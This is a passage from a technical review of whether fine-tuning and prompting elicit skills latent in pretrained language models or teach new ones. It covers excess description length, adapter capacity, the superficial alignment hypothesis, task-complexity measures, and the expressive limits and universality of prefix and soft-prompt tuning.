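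*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* offers a rough outside check. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. This suggests that the dataset was enough to select a skill the large model already had, but not to teach that skill to the smaller ones. However, the study did not measure bits, and smaller models may also be worse at imitating long solutions.

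A low bit count implies that most of the structure behind a fine-tuned behavior came from pretraining. This matters for safety because someone with little data could bring out a dangerous skill if the model were only a few bits away from showing it. The count does not measure how easily later training could reverse the behavior.

### Predicting when a low-rank adapter falls behind

The load on an adapter is the excess description length divided by the number of trained parameters. *Bits That Count* uses this load to predict when parameter-efficient methods will do worse than full fine-tuning. According to Donoway and colleagues, performance drops markedly when the load exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter if training elicits a skill, or roughly 1 bit per parameter if it teaches one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that whole networks store 2 bits of factual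 knowledge per parameter, which is of the same order as the threshold for teaching.

Most ordinary fine-tuning should be well below the limit for teaching. A rank-16 adapter on every matrix of the 32-layer transformer described earlier has 37.7 million parameters. If a model learned one bit of generalizable information from each of a million answer tokens, the load would be only about 0.03 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab similarly found that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning when the dataset is small enough for the adapter. Bits are a more precise measure than dataset size, because two datasets of 1,000 questions can differ a hundredfold in how much the model has to learn from them.

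Adapters reach their limit at a lower load when they only have to elicit a skill. Donoway and colleagues connect this to how little remains to be learned in such tasks, but they treat the thresholds as observations without a theoretical basis. The 8.5 bits of the early-drop case would need 85 to 850 parameters at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, and the 850 bits of the straight-line case would need 850 parameters at 1 bit per parameter. If the thresholds hold for tasks this small, a hundredfold difference in information becomes at most a tenfold difference in parameters, so the number of parameters an update needs is a much weaker sign of eliciting than the number of bits.

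### What can change the count

The count depends on the training algorithm. If a lower learning rate made the early drop take 50 examples instead of 5, the count would be 85 bits instead of 8.5, even with the same base model, data and final loss. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence by arguing that training procedures do differ in how efficiently they use data. But a count inflated by slow training is misleading about whether a skill was latent. Comparisons should use the same procedure, and among runs that reach the same test loss, the lowest count is the most informative about the base model.

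The order of the data matters too. For example, a model might learn nothing from 999 questions answered with a bare letter, but learn which method to use from one example that includes a worked solution. Only the letters count toward the score. The count is 8.5 bits if the worked solution comes fifth, but 850 bits if it comes 500th, the same as in the straight-line case, although the skill was latent all along. Averaging over random orders also gives about 850. A high count can therefore mean that the data were poorly suited to eliciting a skill the model already had. Order affects the count less in less extreme datasets, and when examples are drawn at random, it changes the result of a particular run but not the expected count.

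Small counts are also hard to measure precisely. The formula multiplies the final test loss by the number of examples, so with 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss shifts the result by 10 bits, more than the 8.5-bit total in the early-drop case. A large test set helps reduce this error. Random variation in the training losses adds error that grows with the square root of the number of examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variance across datasets or orderings.

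The test distribution can change the sign of the result. Suppose all 1,000 training questions concern a topic that makes up 1% of the test, and the loss on that topic falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.3. If the model is tested on that topic alone, the count is 1,150 − 300, or 850 bits. On the full test, the loss on the other 99% of questions is still 2 bits each, so the average test loss is 1.983 bits and the count is 1,150 − 1,983, or −833 bits. The model learned the same things in both cases. The count is guaranteed not to be negative on average only if the training and test questions come from the same distribution and training does not make the model worse on it.

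Yang and colleagues' measure, prequential regret, subtracts the finished model's loss on the training answers, so it needs no test set. They prove that when a model fits nearly all of its training data, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, regret had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

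Regret, however, includes memorized answers. A model that memorized 1,000 random four-choice labels would have a regret of 2,000 bits but an excess description length of zero or less. Regret is therefore more useful for measuring how much an adapter has stored, and excess description length for how much of a skill the model had to learn.

Neither figure shows how a model produces its answers. A lower test loss may come from a sound method or from a regularity that happens to hold in both datasets. The theory of excess description length so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so Alice has no fixed list of labels to send. Donoway and colleagues leave extending the theory to this case for future work.

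## The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that fine-tuning mostly elicits skills is older than these attempts to count bits. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named its best-known form the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant, often called post-training, which is usually instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

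The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities.
2. Alignment mainly changes the style and format of its responses.
3. A rather small set of examples is therefore enough to align it.

The claim that tuning needs very few examples can be true where the claim that it only elicits what a model already has is false, and vice versa. Some of the password-locked models described earlier needed a few hundred examples to recover a skill they already had, whereas a single example can teach a model a fact it has never seen.

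### One thousand examples

To test the third claim, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 requests and responses, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The team used no reinforcement learning.

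Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with five other systems on 300 requests. In 43% of cases, they rated LIMA's response as good as or better than that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, breaks that figure down into the 18% of cases where raters preferred LIMA and the 25% where they found neither response significantly better. Raters preferred GPT-4 in the remaining 57%.

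The comparison with Alpaca 65B is better evidence for the third claim, because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples, yet raters preferred LIMA 53% of the time and Alpaca 26%. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, and ChatGPT's grades for the responses did not improve. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

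LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one exchange. In ten test conversations, the team judged 45.2% of its 42 replies excellent and 15 of them failures. After they added 30 sample conversations to the training data, 76.1% of 46 replies were excellent and only one failed. The test was small, but LIMA could converse to some extent before training on the 30 conversations, which suggests that they elicited a skill it already had.

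As training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT graded the model's responses higher. A measure based on test loss, such as excess description length, could therefore miss this kind of improvement in alignment.

### What preference ratings measure

Ratings are a reasonable way to judge advice, letters and stories, which have no answer key. Zhou and colleagues' human raters agreed about 80% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of two raters called a tie. An objection in the LessWrong post is that the team ran no standard tests of knowledge or programming. One reader replied that those tests also have defects, such as questions that leak into training data.

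More seriously, a rater can prefer a wrong answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time.

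On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o's preferences did follow accuracy. It favored the copy trained on that task 57% to 20%, and that copy was also correct more often, 36% to 21%. Ratings can therefore be badly wrong on some tasks but not others, and finding out which requires an answer key.

Length may also affect the ratings. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets. Models trained on them consistently beat models trained on carefully selected examples such as LIMA's, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as judges. Longer examples may teach more, or the judges may rate longer answers higher. Either way, LIMA's results support the claim that a few examples can produce a highly rated assistant, but they are weak evidence about what the assistant can do.

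### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the claim about style more directly. They compared base models with their aligned versions in three steps:

1. The aligned model writes a response, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the request and the response so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
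3. The rank it gives to the aligned model's choice shows how far alignment has shifted that position.

The comparison used 1,000 requests and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The base model's top-ranked token matched the aligned model's 77.7% of the time, and the aligned model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens ranked below the top three were mostly words that set a tone or organize an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with apologies and refusals. In a response about a dog breed, the two models' top-ranked tokens matched for the answer "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight. The differences were largest near the start of a response. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

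The method makes the base model look more capable than it is. At every position, the base model is given text that the aligned model generated, and continuing a well-planned answer is easier than planning one.

A small share of tokens can also make a large difference in reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. As the base model wrote solutions, the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Accuracy rose toward the trained model's level as they replaced more tokens. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the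 base model's level.

At those critical positions, training mostly raised the probability of tokens that the base model already considered likely. This fits the view that training elicited the reasoning, but the gain in accuracy was more than a change of style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to mathematics and reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning shifted only a few tokens, mainly words for computation and reasoning, while supervised training shifted many more, including words that only affect format. The stylistic pattern that Lin and colleagues found in chat training may therefore not hold for other kinds of training.

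### Three examples in a prompt

If alignment mainly changes style, a prompt should be able to replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt containing a general description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges. They gave it to base models without training them further. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

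| Model | Base model, plain template | Base model, three examples | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt contains almost no information that would help answer 1,000 unrelated requests, so under the dictionary rule it elicits skills rather than teaching them. With the full prompt, Llama 2 7B's safety grade also rose from 1.57 to 4.29. One of the prompt's three samples is a tactful reply to someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money.

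These grades have the same weakness as other ratings, although human comparisons matched the model judges' 87.8% of the time. The prompted models were still weak at coding and mathematics, which Lin and colleagues say may need training.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for the point at which further examples stop helping. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, programming, two-step questions and instruction following, with datasets of up to 10,000 examples or so. Scores rose with the number of examples D according to a power law:

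score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The curve has to level off eventually because a score cannot exceed 100%, but it had not done so within the range tested.

They then had GPT-4o classify the errors on mathematics and two-step questions. Formatting errors dropped sharply with the first 100 examples and changed little afterwards, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the dataset grew. The results therefore matched Zhou and colleagues' prediction for style but not for reasoning.

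A steady gain doesn't prove that the examples taught the model to reason, because the model could also improve by more reliably using a method it already knows. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations. Their results are strongest as evidence against the claim about data.

They tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Each event came with a direct question and a question that needed one more step. For example, the direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. They trained one copy of the model on two-step reasoning beforehand, using no facts from after the cutoff.

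| Model | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, trained on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Reasoning-trained model | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-trained model, trained on the events | 81% | 55% |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts that the models had not learned in pretraining. The direct questions were also the training questions, so those scores measure memorization. The two-step scores are better evidence that the models could use what they had learned. Some questions must have been answerable without the news, since reasoning training alone raised the direct score from 8% to 32%.

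The experiment rules out the stronger claim that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge. It is still consistent with Zhou and colleagues' description of ordinary alignment, because they wrote that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining, and ordinary alignment data contain few recent facts.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment consists of choosing different words. They froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its last matrix, which produces the next-token probabilities, and trained that matrix to match the aligned version's predictions as closely as possible. Changing this matrix can alter which word the model picks, but not how the layers below combine information from different parts of the text.

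The new output layer removed all the toxic and unsafe responses in the tests, just as full alignment did. This is consistent with other evidence that safety training is shallow. The layer also recovered an average of 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics.

| Test and model | Base model | New output layer | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K), 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
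| Mathematics (GSM8K), 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On a problem about a bakery order, the base model added the prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new output layer, it wrote out each step much as the aligned model did, but it gave the sum of 204, 160 and 330 as 894. The aligned model gave the correct total, 694. Better organization explains part of the gain in mathematics, but correct arithmetic required changes deeper in the network.

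That does not show that alignment taught arithmetic. A skill may be latent in the middle layers, and a small change there could bring it out when a new output layer could not. The output layer is also large. In Llama 2 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, more than three times as many as the rank-16 adapter described earlier, which was applied to every matrix. Chen and colleagues measured how deep in the network the changes from alignment go, not how much information they contain.

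### Eliciting that is not superficial

Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, accepts that post-training mostly elicits skills but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then improves the aerodynamics and other systems during the year, often gaining more speed from these changes than from a new chassis. In one project, Lambert's team raised a model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

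Lambert's main objection is that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can make a base model write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of other reasoning tests. On this view, a change can be substantial and still draw on behavior that was latent in the base model. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but considers eliciting latent ones far more efficient for now and admits it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

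As evidence, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can produce larger gains in mathematics than supervised training on millions of examples. The comparison is suggestive but imprecise, because the number of problems understates how much feedback a model gets from reinforcement learning. The model can attempt each problem many times and receive a score for every attempt. Li and Liu also warn against treating supervised training as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, because either method can elicit a capability or create one.

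### The length of the shortest program

Much of this dispute comes from words that nobody had defined, such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length in bits. They define two quantities for a task T and a target score δ:

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

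C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model with weights θ

They call these the task's complexity without and with the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, complexity is large without the model and small with it. Unlike excess description length, these quantities do not depend on how efficient a particular training run is.

In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any data it needs. The model and standard software libraries do not count toward its length. The team built three kinds of program:

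- A prompt program stores a few examples and places them before each question.
- A training program stores examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers.
- An adapter program stores the trained weights of a low-rank adapter.

Prompts and training examples take up little space because the program uses the model's predictions to compress them. Prompts, data and parameters are all stored in the program, so they can be compared by how much they add to its length. Prompts tended to give the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

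The team tested three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. The table gives some of the best programs found for each. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations.

| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 4,358 | 72.2% |
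| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 50 billion | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |

The first program is only 545 bytes long, and most of it is probably code. The script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits for the compressed prompt. The methods of school mathematics could not fit in that space, so Olmo3-32B must already have had nearly everything it needed for that score. The translation program, which raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 BLEU, is even shorter.

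SmolLM3 seems to be the opposite case, because its score on GSM8K leveled off only near 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, but most of those bits reflect an inefficient way of storing the result. The best program stored a fully fine-tuned copy of the model, whose 3 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits. The compressed training data took up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program could in principle store the data and repeat the same training run to produce the same copy with less than a thousandth of the bits.

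### Random weights and post-trained weights

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to networks with random weights. Their best program for a random Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey rules such as "use only lowercase", the random network scored 26.6% and the pretrained model 68.5%. A response can satisfy some of these rules by accident, for instance by containing no commas, which makes the random network's score less surprising.

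These methods could learn to read digits with random weights, but without pretraining they achieved almost nothing on school mathematics. This is strong evidence that pretraining supplied most of what the short programs relied on.

Post-training then made the programs much shorter. After pretraining, Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing to the surface what the model had learned earlier.

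The result has other possible explanations. The team acknowledges that the post-training data included training examples for both tests, and they ran two further tasks to help separate this effect. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, after a middle stage of training on another 3.2 trillion. If all this training had taught the model something new, programs would also become shorter, because they would no longer have to supply a skill that was already in the weights. The more informative number is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score from the pretrained weights.

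### How the restatement answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A task can need very little information for a good score and far more for an excellent one. Olmo3-32B's score rose by only 6.2 points when the program became 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not do substantially better. This answer works, but it requires giving up the idea that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance.

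They reply to Chen and colleagues that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. Retraining only that layer in Olmo3-7B gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods. They see no reason to call a skill superficial only if it can be obtained by changing the output layer alone.

They also correct an argument for the view they support. Another team had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed training data.

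The restatement can only give upper bounds on a task's complexity, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. These bounds can show that a task needs little information given the model, but not that it needs a lot. The team also could not estimate how long a program would need to be without a model, so they have to assume that it would be long for school mathematics. They set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. The adapters for GSM8K were trained on 395,000 examples, so a short program can still take a lot of data to find.

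### Which versions survive

The claim about style holds for ordinary chat, where a prompt of about 1,000 tokens can achieve most of what alignment training does. It fails for mathematics, where training changes more than the wording. The claim about data is correct for format but not for reasoning, at least if the goal is the best score a model can reach. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge an assistant uses, but developers can add facts afterwards.

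The weakest version of the hypothesis has the best support. It holds that pretraining greatly reduces the information needed to reach a good score on many tasks. This does not limit what fine-tuning can add or imply that every skill of a fine-tuned model was latent. SmolLM3's post-training raised its best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and none of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built from the pretrained weights came close to 82.8%. It is unknown whether a short program could reach that score.

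## What soft prompts and prefixes cannot change

The case that tuning only elicits skills is easiest to make for soft prompts and prefixes, because they leave all of the model's weights frozen. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) supports it with a proof that a prefix cannot change the proportions in which an attention head divides its attention among the input tokens. The prefix can only scale that attention down and add a vector in a fixed direction to the head's output. The result also covers text prompts and soft prompts, because a prefix can hold the vectors the model would compute for either at each layer.

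### One attention head

As described earlier, a head weights each token by how well its key matches the current position's query. Write w for that weight before scaling, a for the token's share of the attention, v for its value and t for the head's output:

aⱼ = wⱼ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

t = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

A prefix of one trained vector adds one more weight, w₀, and one more value, v₀. The other weights stay as they were, because they depend only on the input and the frozen matrices. If the prefix takes a share p of the attention, each input token's share shrinks from aⱼ to (1 − p)aⱼ, and the output becomes

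t′ = p v₀ + (1 − p) t

Here is an example with three input tokens and invented numbers.

| | Weight | Share without prefix | Share with prefix | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (2, 0) |
| Second token | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0, 10) |
| Third token | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | (5, 5) |
| Prefix | 10 | None | 0.50 | (6, 0) |

The prefix changes the output from (2, 4) to (4, 2), which is half of (6, 0) plus half of (2, 4). The input tokens still share their attention in the ratio 5:3:2, and no choice of prefix can make the third token receive more attention than the first. Full fine-tuning or a low-rank adapter on the query or key matrix can, because both change how the attention weights are computed.

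This limit hardly matters for a single input. Suppose a task needs the shares reversed, to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, giving an output of (2.9, 5.5). A prefix that has the value (3.8, 7) and receives half the attention produces exactly that output without reversing the shares.

The prefix that worked for the first input fails on a second one. This input ends in the same third token, and its first two tokens have the same weights as before but the values (0, 10) and (2, 0). With the shares reversed, the output should be (3.1, 4.5). The head's output without a prefix is (1.6, 6), and the prefix pulls it toward (3.8, 7), so the second number rises when it should fall. No prefix vector works for both inputs, because solving for one gives a share of 1.5 and shares cannot exceed 1.

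Adding more prefix vectors does not help here. A longer prefix still adds a mixture of its vectors, in proportions that depend only on the query of the token being processed. If the same token comes third in both inputs, it gets the same mixture in both. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. For a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, they constructed two training examples that share a token and that no soft prompt of any length can fit. When they trained soft prompts on such pairs, increasing the prompt length beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error. A rank-2 adapter on the feed-forward part fit the same pairs almost perfectly.

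A longer prefix can add different mixtures for different queries, but trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on GPT-2 to recognize emotions. In the first layer, the ten vectors received nearly constant shares of attention whatever the input, so together they acted much like a single vector. In the third layer, however, the shares of three vectors varied widely.

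### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested how this limit affects learning by training small transformers from scratch, so they knew every task each model had been trained on. The inputs were strings of digits, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Tasks in pretraining | Later training | Task tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Full fine-tuning | Sort descending | 85% |
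| Sort ascending | Prefix, 1 vector | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Prefix, 1 vector | Each of the four | 90–98% |
| Same four | Prefix, 12 vectors | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| Same four | Prefix, 12 vectors | Count copies of each digit | 1% |
| Same four | LoRA, rank 1 | Count copies of each digit | 92% |

The first model had one layer with one attention head, and it sorted digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Its head attended to the smallest digits first. Descending order requires attending to the largest first. Full fine-tuning taught the model to do this, though its accuracy on ascending order fell to zero, while a prefix could not teach it at all. The two tasks look almost identical to a person, so similarity between tasks is a poor guide to whether a model that can do one already has the abilities the other needs. Removing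 a prefix restores the original model exactly, so no fine-tuned behavior is easier to undo than behavior that depends on a prefix.

The second model had four heads and learned four tasks, but nothing in its input showed which one to perform, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. Adding a single trained vector made it perform any chosen task reliably. Picking one of four equally likely tasks takes only two bits of information, so this is a clear case of eliciting a latent skill. The experimenters suggest that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the added vector determines which result the feed-forward part uses. In support of this, they found that adding a prefix grouped the attention layer's outputs into a separate cluster for each task.

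A deeper model trained on the same tasks also learned to sort and then add 1, a combination it had never practiced. It failed to learn to replace each digit with the number of times it appears, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. This task is not especially hard, since two layers with two heads can solve it exactly, but it requires both finding matching digits and counting them, which none of the four earlier tasks did.

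The LoRA adapter learned the task with exactly as many parameters as the 12-vector prefix, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few. The adapter changed only the feed-forward parts, which suggests that a new task does not always require new attention matrices. Changing how the model processes each token also changes what later attention layers receive, and this was evidently enough. The difference must lie in how the trained parameters act on the input. The adapter's parameters multiply each token's vector, whereas a prefix affects a layer's output only by adding a vector and taking a share of the attention.

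These models were trained on at most four tasks, so it is easy to find one they cannot do. Pretraining exposes a large language model to a vast range of tasks, and many tasks that seem new will be combinations of old ones. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found apply to models trained at that scale.

### Why depth complicates the proof

The formula for t′ holds for every attention head in a deep network, as long as t is the output the head would produce from the same inputs without a prefix. From the second layer up, however, the inputs are no longer the same, because the prefix has already altered the first layer's output. Petrov and colleagues worked out the consequence for two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the match between the query at position i and the key at position j becomes

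pᵢpⱼ vᵀHv + (1 − pᵢ)pⱼ tᵢᵀHv + pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) vᵀHtⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

Here v is the value of the first layer's prefix, and H combines the second layer's frozen query and key matrices. The term vᵀHtⱼ depends on the content of token j, so it can increase attention to some tokens relative to others. In the example above, suppose it raised the third token's match enough to increase its weight from 2 to 10. The three shares would change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.28, 0.17 and 0.56. A prefix can therefore change the relative attention among content tokens one layer later, although it cannot do so within its own layer.

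The prefix is still limited because it can only scale the last term, tᵢᵀHtⱼ, which is the only one that compares the two tokens with each other. Full fine-tuning can change H and so create a new kind of comparison. This may be why counting copies was so difficult, since the task requires matching each digit with its copies.

Real models have feed-forward parts between the attention layers, and often dozens of layers, so a small change in the first layer can have complicated effects further up. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes are still less expressive than full fine-tuning in deep models, but they leave the formal analysis to future work. Wang and colleagues proved a limit for deep networks. If no layer magnifies differences between its inputs too much, the network never gives two different inputs exactly the same output, so no prompt can teach it a task that requires this. Their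 proof depends on a cap on the size of the prompt vectors. When they trained a soft prompt on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the vectors kept growing until the loss leveled off, so the cap may not hold in practice.

### Frozen models that a prompt can make do anything

By contrast, a second paper by the same team, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), shows that a specially designed frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. One part of each prefix vector acts as a key that marks a location on the sphere, and another part acts as a value that stores the correct output for that location. An input attends most to the locations nearest to it, so the head returns an average of the stored outputs, weighted toward those nearby. Adding more prefix vectors makes the approximation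 closer. With two more layers than there are input tokens, a transformer of this kind can approximate any continuous function of a whole sequence.

This is consistent with the earlier proof because the construction in *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) relies on how the input tokens attend to the prompt and never changes how they attend to one another. Petrov recounts trying to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit by searching for two functions that no single transformer could be prompted to compute, and instead proving the opposite.

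The prefix may have to be extremely long. For inputs with nine coordinates, the team's upper bound on its length grows as the error to the power of −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. When training can change the weights, the same improvement takes roughly 256 times as many parameters. The length actually needed may be far below the bound, but other work also finds enormous prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of soft-prompt vectors a one-layer, one-head transformer needs to memorize any dataset grows exponentially with the size of the inputs and the precision required. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that one earlier construction needs more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ such vectors to memorize two tiny input-output pairs.

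Whether a prefix teaches or elicits a skill depends more on where the information comes from than on the prefix's length. In the sphere construction, the frozen head contains no information about the function and only looks up answers stored in the prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a suitable soft prompt can make a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones. An untrained network has no latent skills, so the prompt must supply everything specific to the task.

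Wang and colleagues had earlier built a universal transformer that seems to be the opposite case. They rounded all inputs and outputs to a grid, listed every possible function between them, and wrote the list into the frozen weights. The prompt is an index into that list. If inputs and outputs are pairs of numbers, with each number rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, which makes 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, functions. An index into that list takes about 664 bits, the same as writing out the 100 answers directly (100 × log₂ 100). Although every function is in the weights, none is latent in the sense used here, because selecting one takes as much information as stating it in full.

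*Ask, and it shall be given* extends universality from continuous functions to computer programs, proving that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. This does not show that every skill is latent in the transformer, just as an ordinary computer's ability to run any program does not show that all software is latent in its processor.

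These proofs refute the general claim that prompting can only elicit skills, but they do not show that the prompts people train in practice do more than elicit them.

### What training finds

A proof that some prompt exists for some frozen model does not show that ordinary pretrained models have suitable weights. Petrov and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that pretraining on real data would produce the weights in their construction for whole sequences. They find it more plausible that a prefix changes how a model processes individual tokens, while information still moves between tokens in patterns fixed in pretraining. They also leave open whether gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce a universal model at all.

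The other question is whether training would find the right prompt if one exists. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformers* guarantees this only for extremely long prefixes in a simplified mathematical setting. Results with short prefixes are less encouraging. Prefix training was unstable until Li and Liang added their auxiliary network, and the soft prompt that Hu, Shen and colleagues trained on GPT-3 performed well below a rank-1 adapter.

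Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. That inference is reasonable for their small models, because they controlled the training. But a large model might have the skill even if no prefix can elicit it, or training might have missed a prefix that works. On GPT-3, a very small adapter closed almost all of the soft prompt's deficit, so the deficit is hard to attribute to a missing skill.

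Short soft prompts have enough storage space for a good deal of new material, but the frozen model limits how much of it can be used. At 16 bits per parameter, the 20-vector soft prompt described earlier takes up about 1.3 million bits, while the 100 answers above can be written out in 664 bits.

### Tokens that stand for skills

*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes using trained tokens to give a model new skills without changing its weights. Each skill token is a short run of trained vectors, usually 20. It works like a soft prompt, but it goes where the skill's name would appear in the request, so one request can combine several skills.

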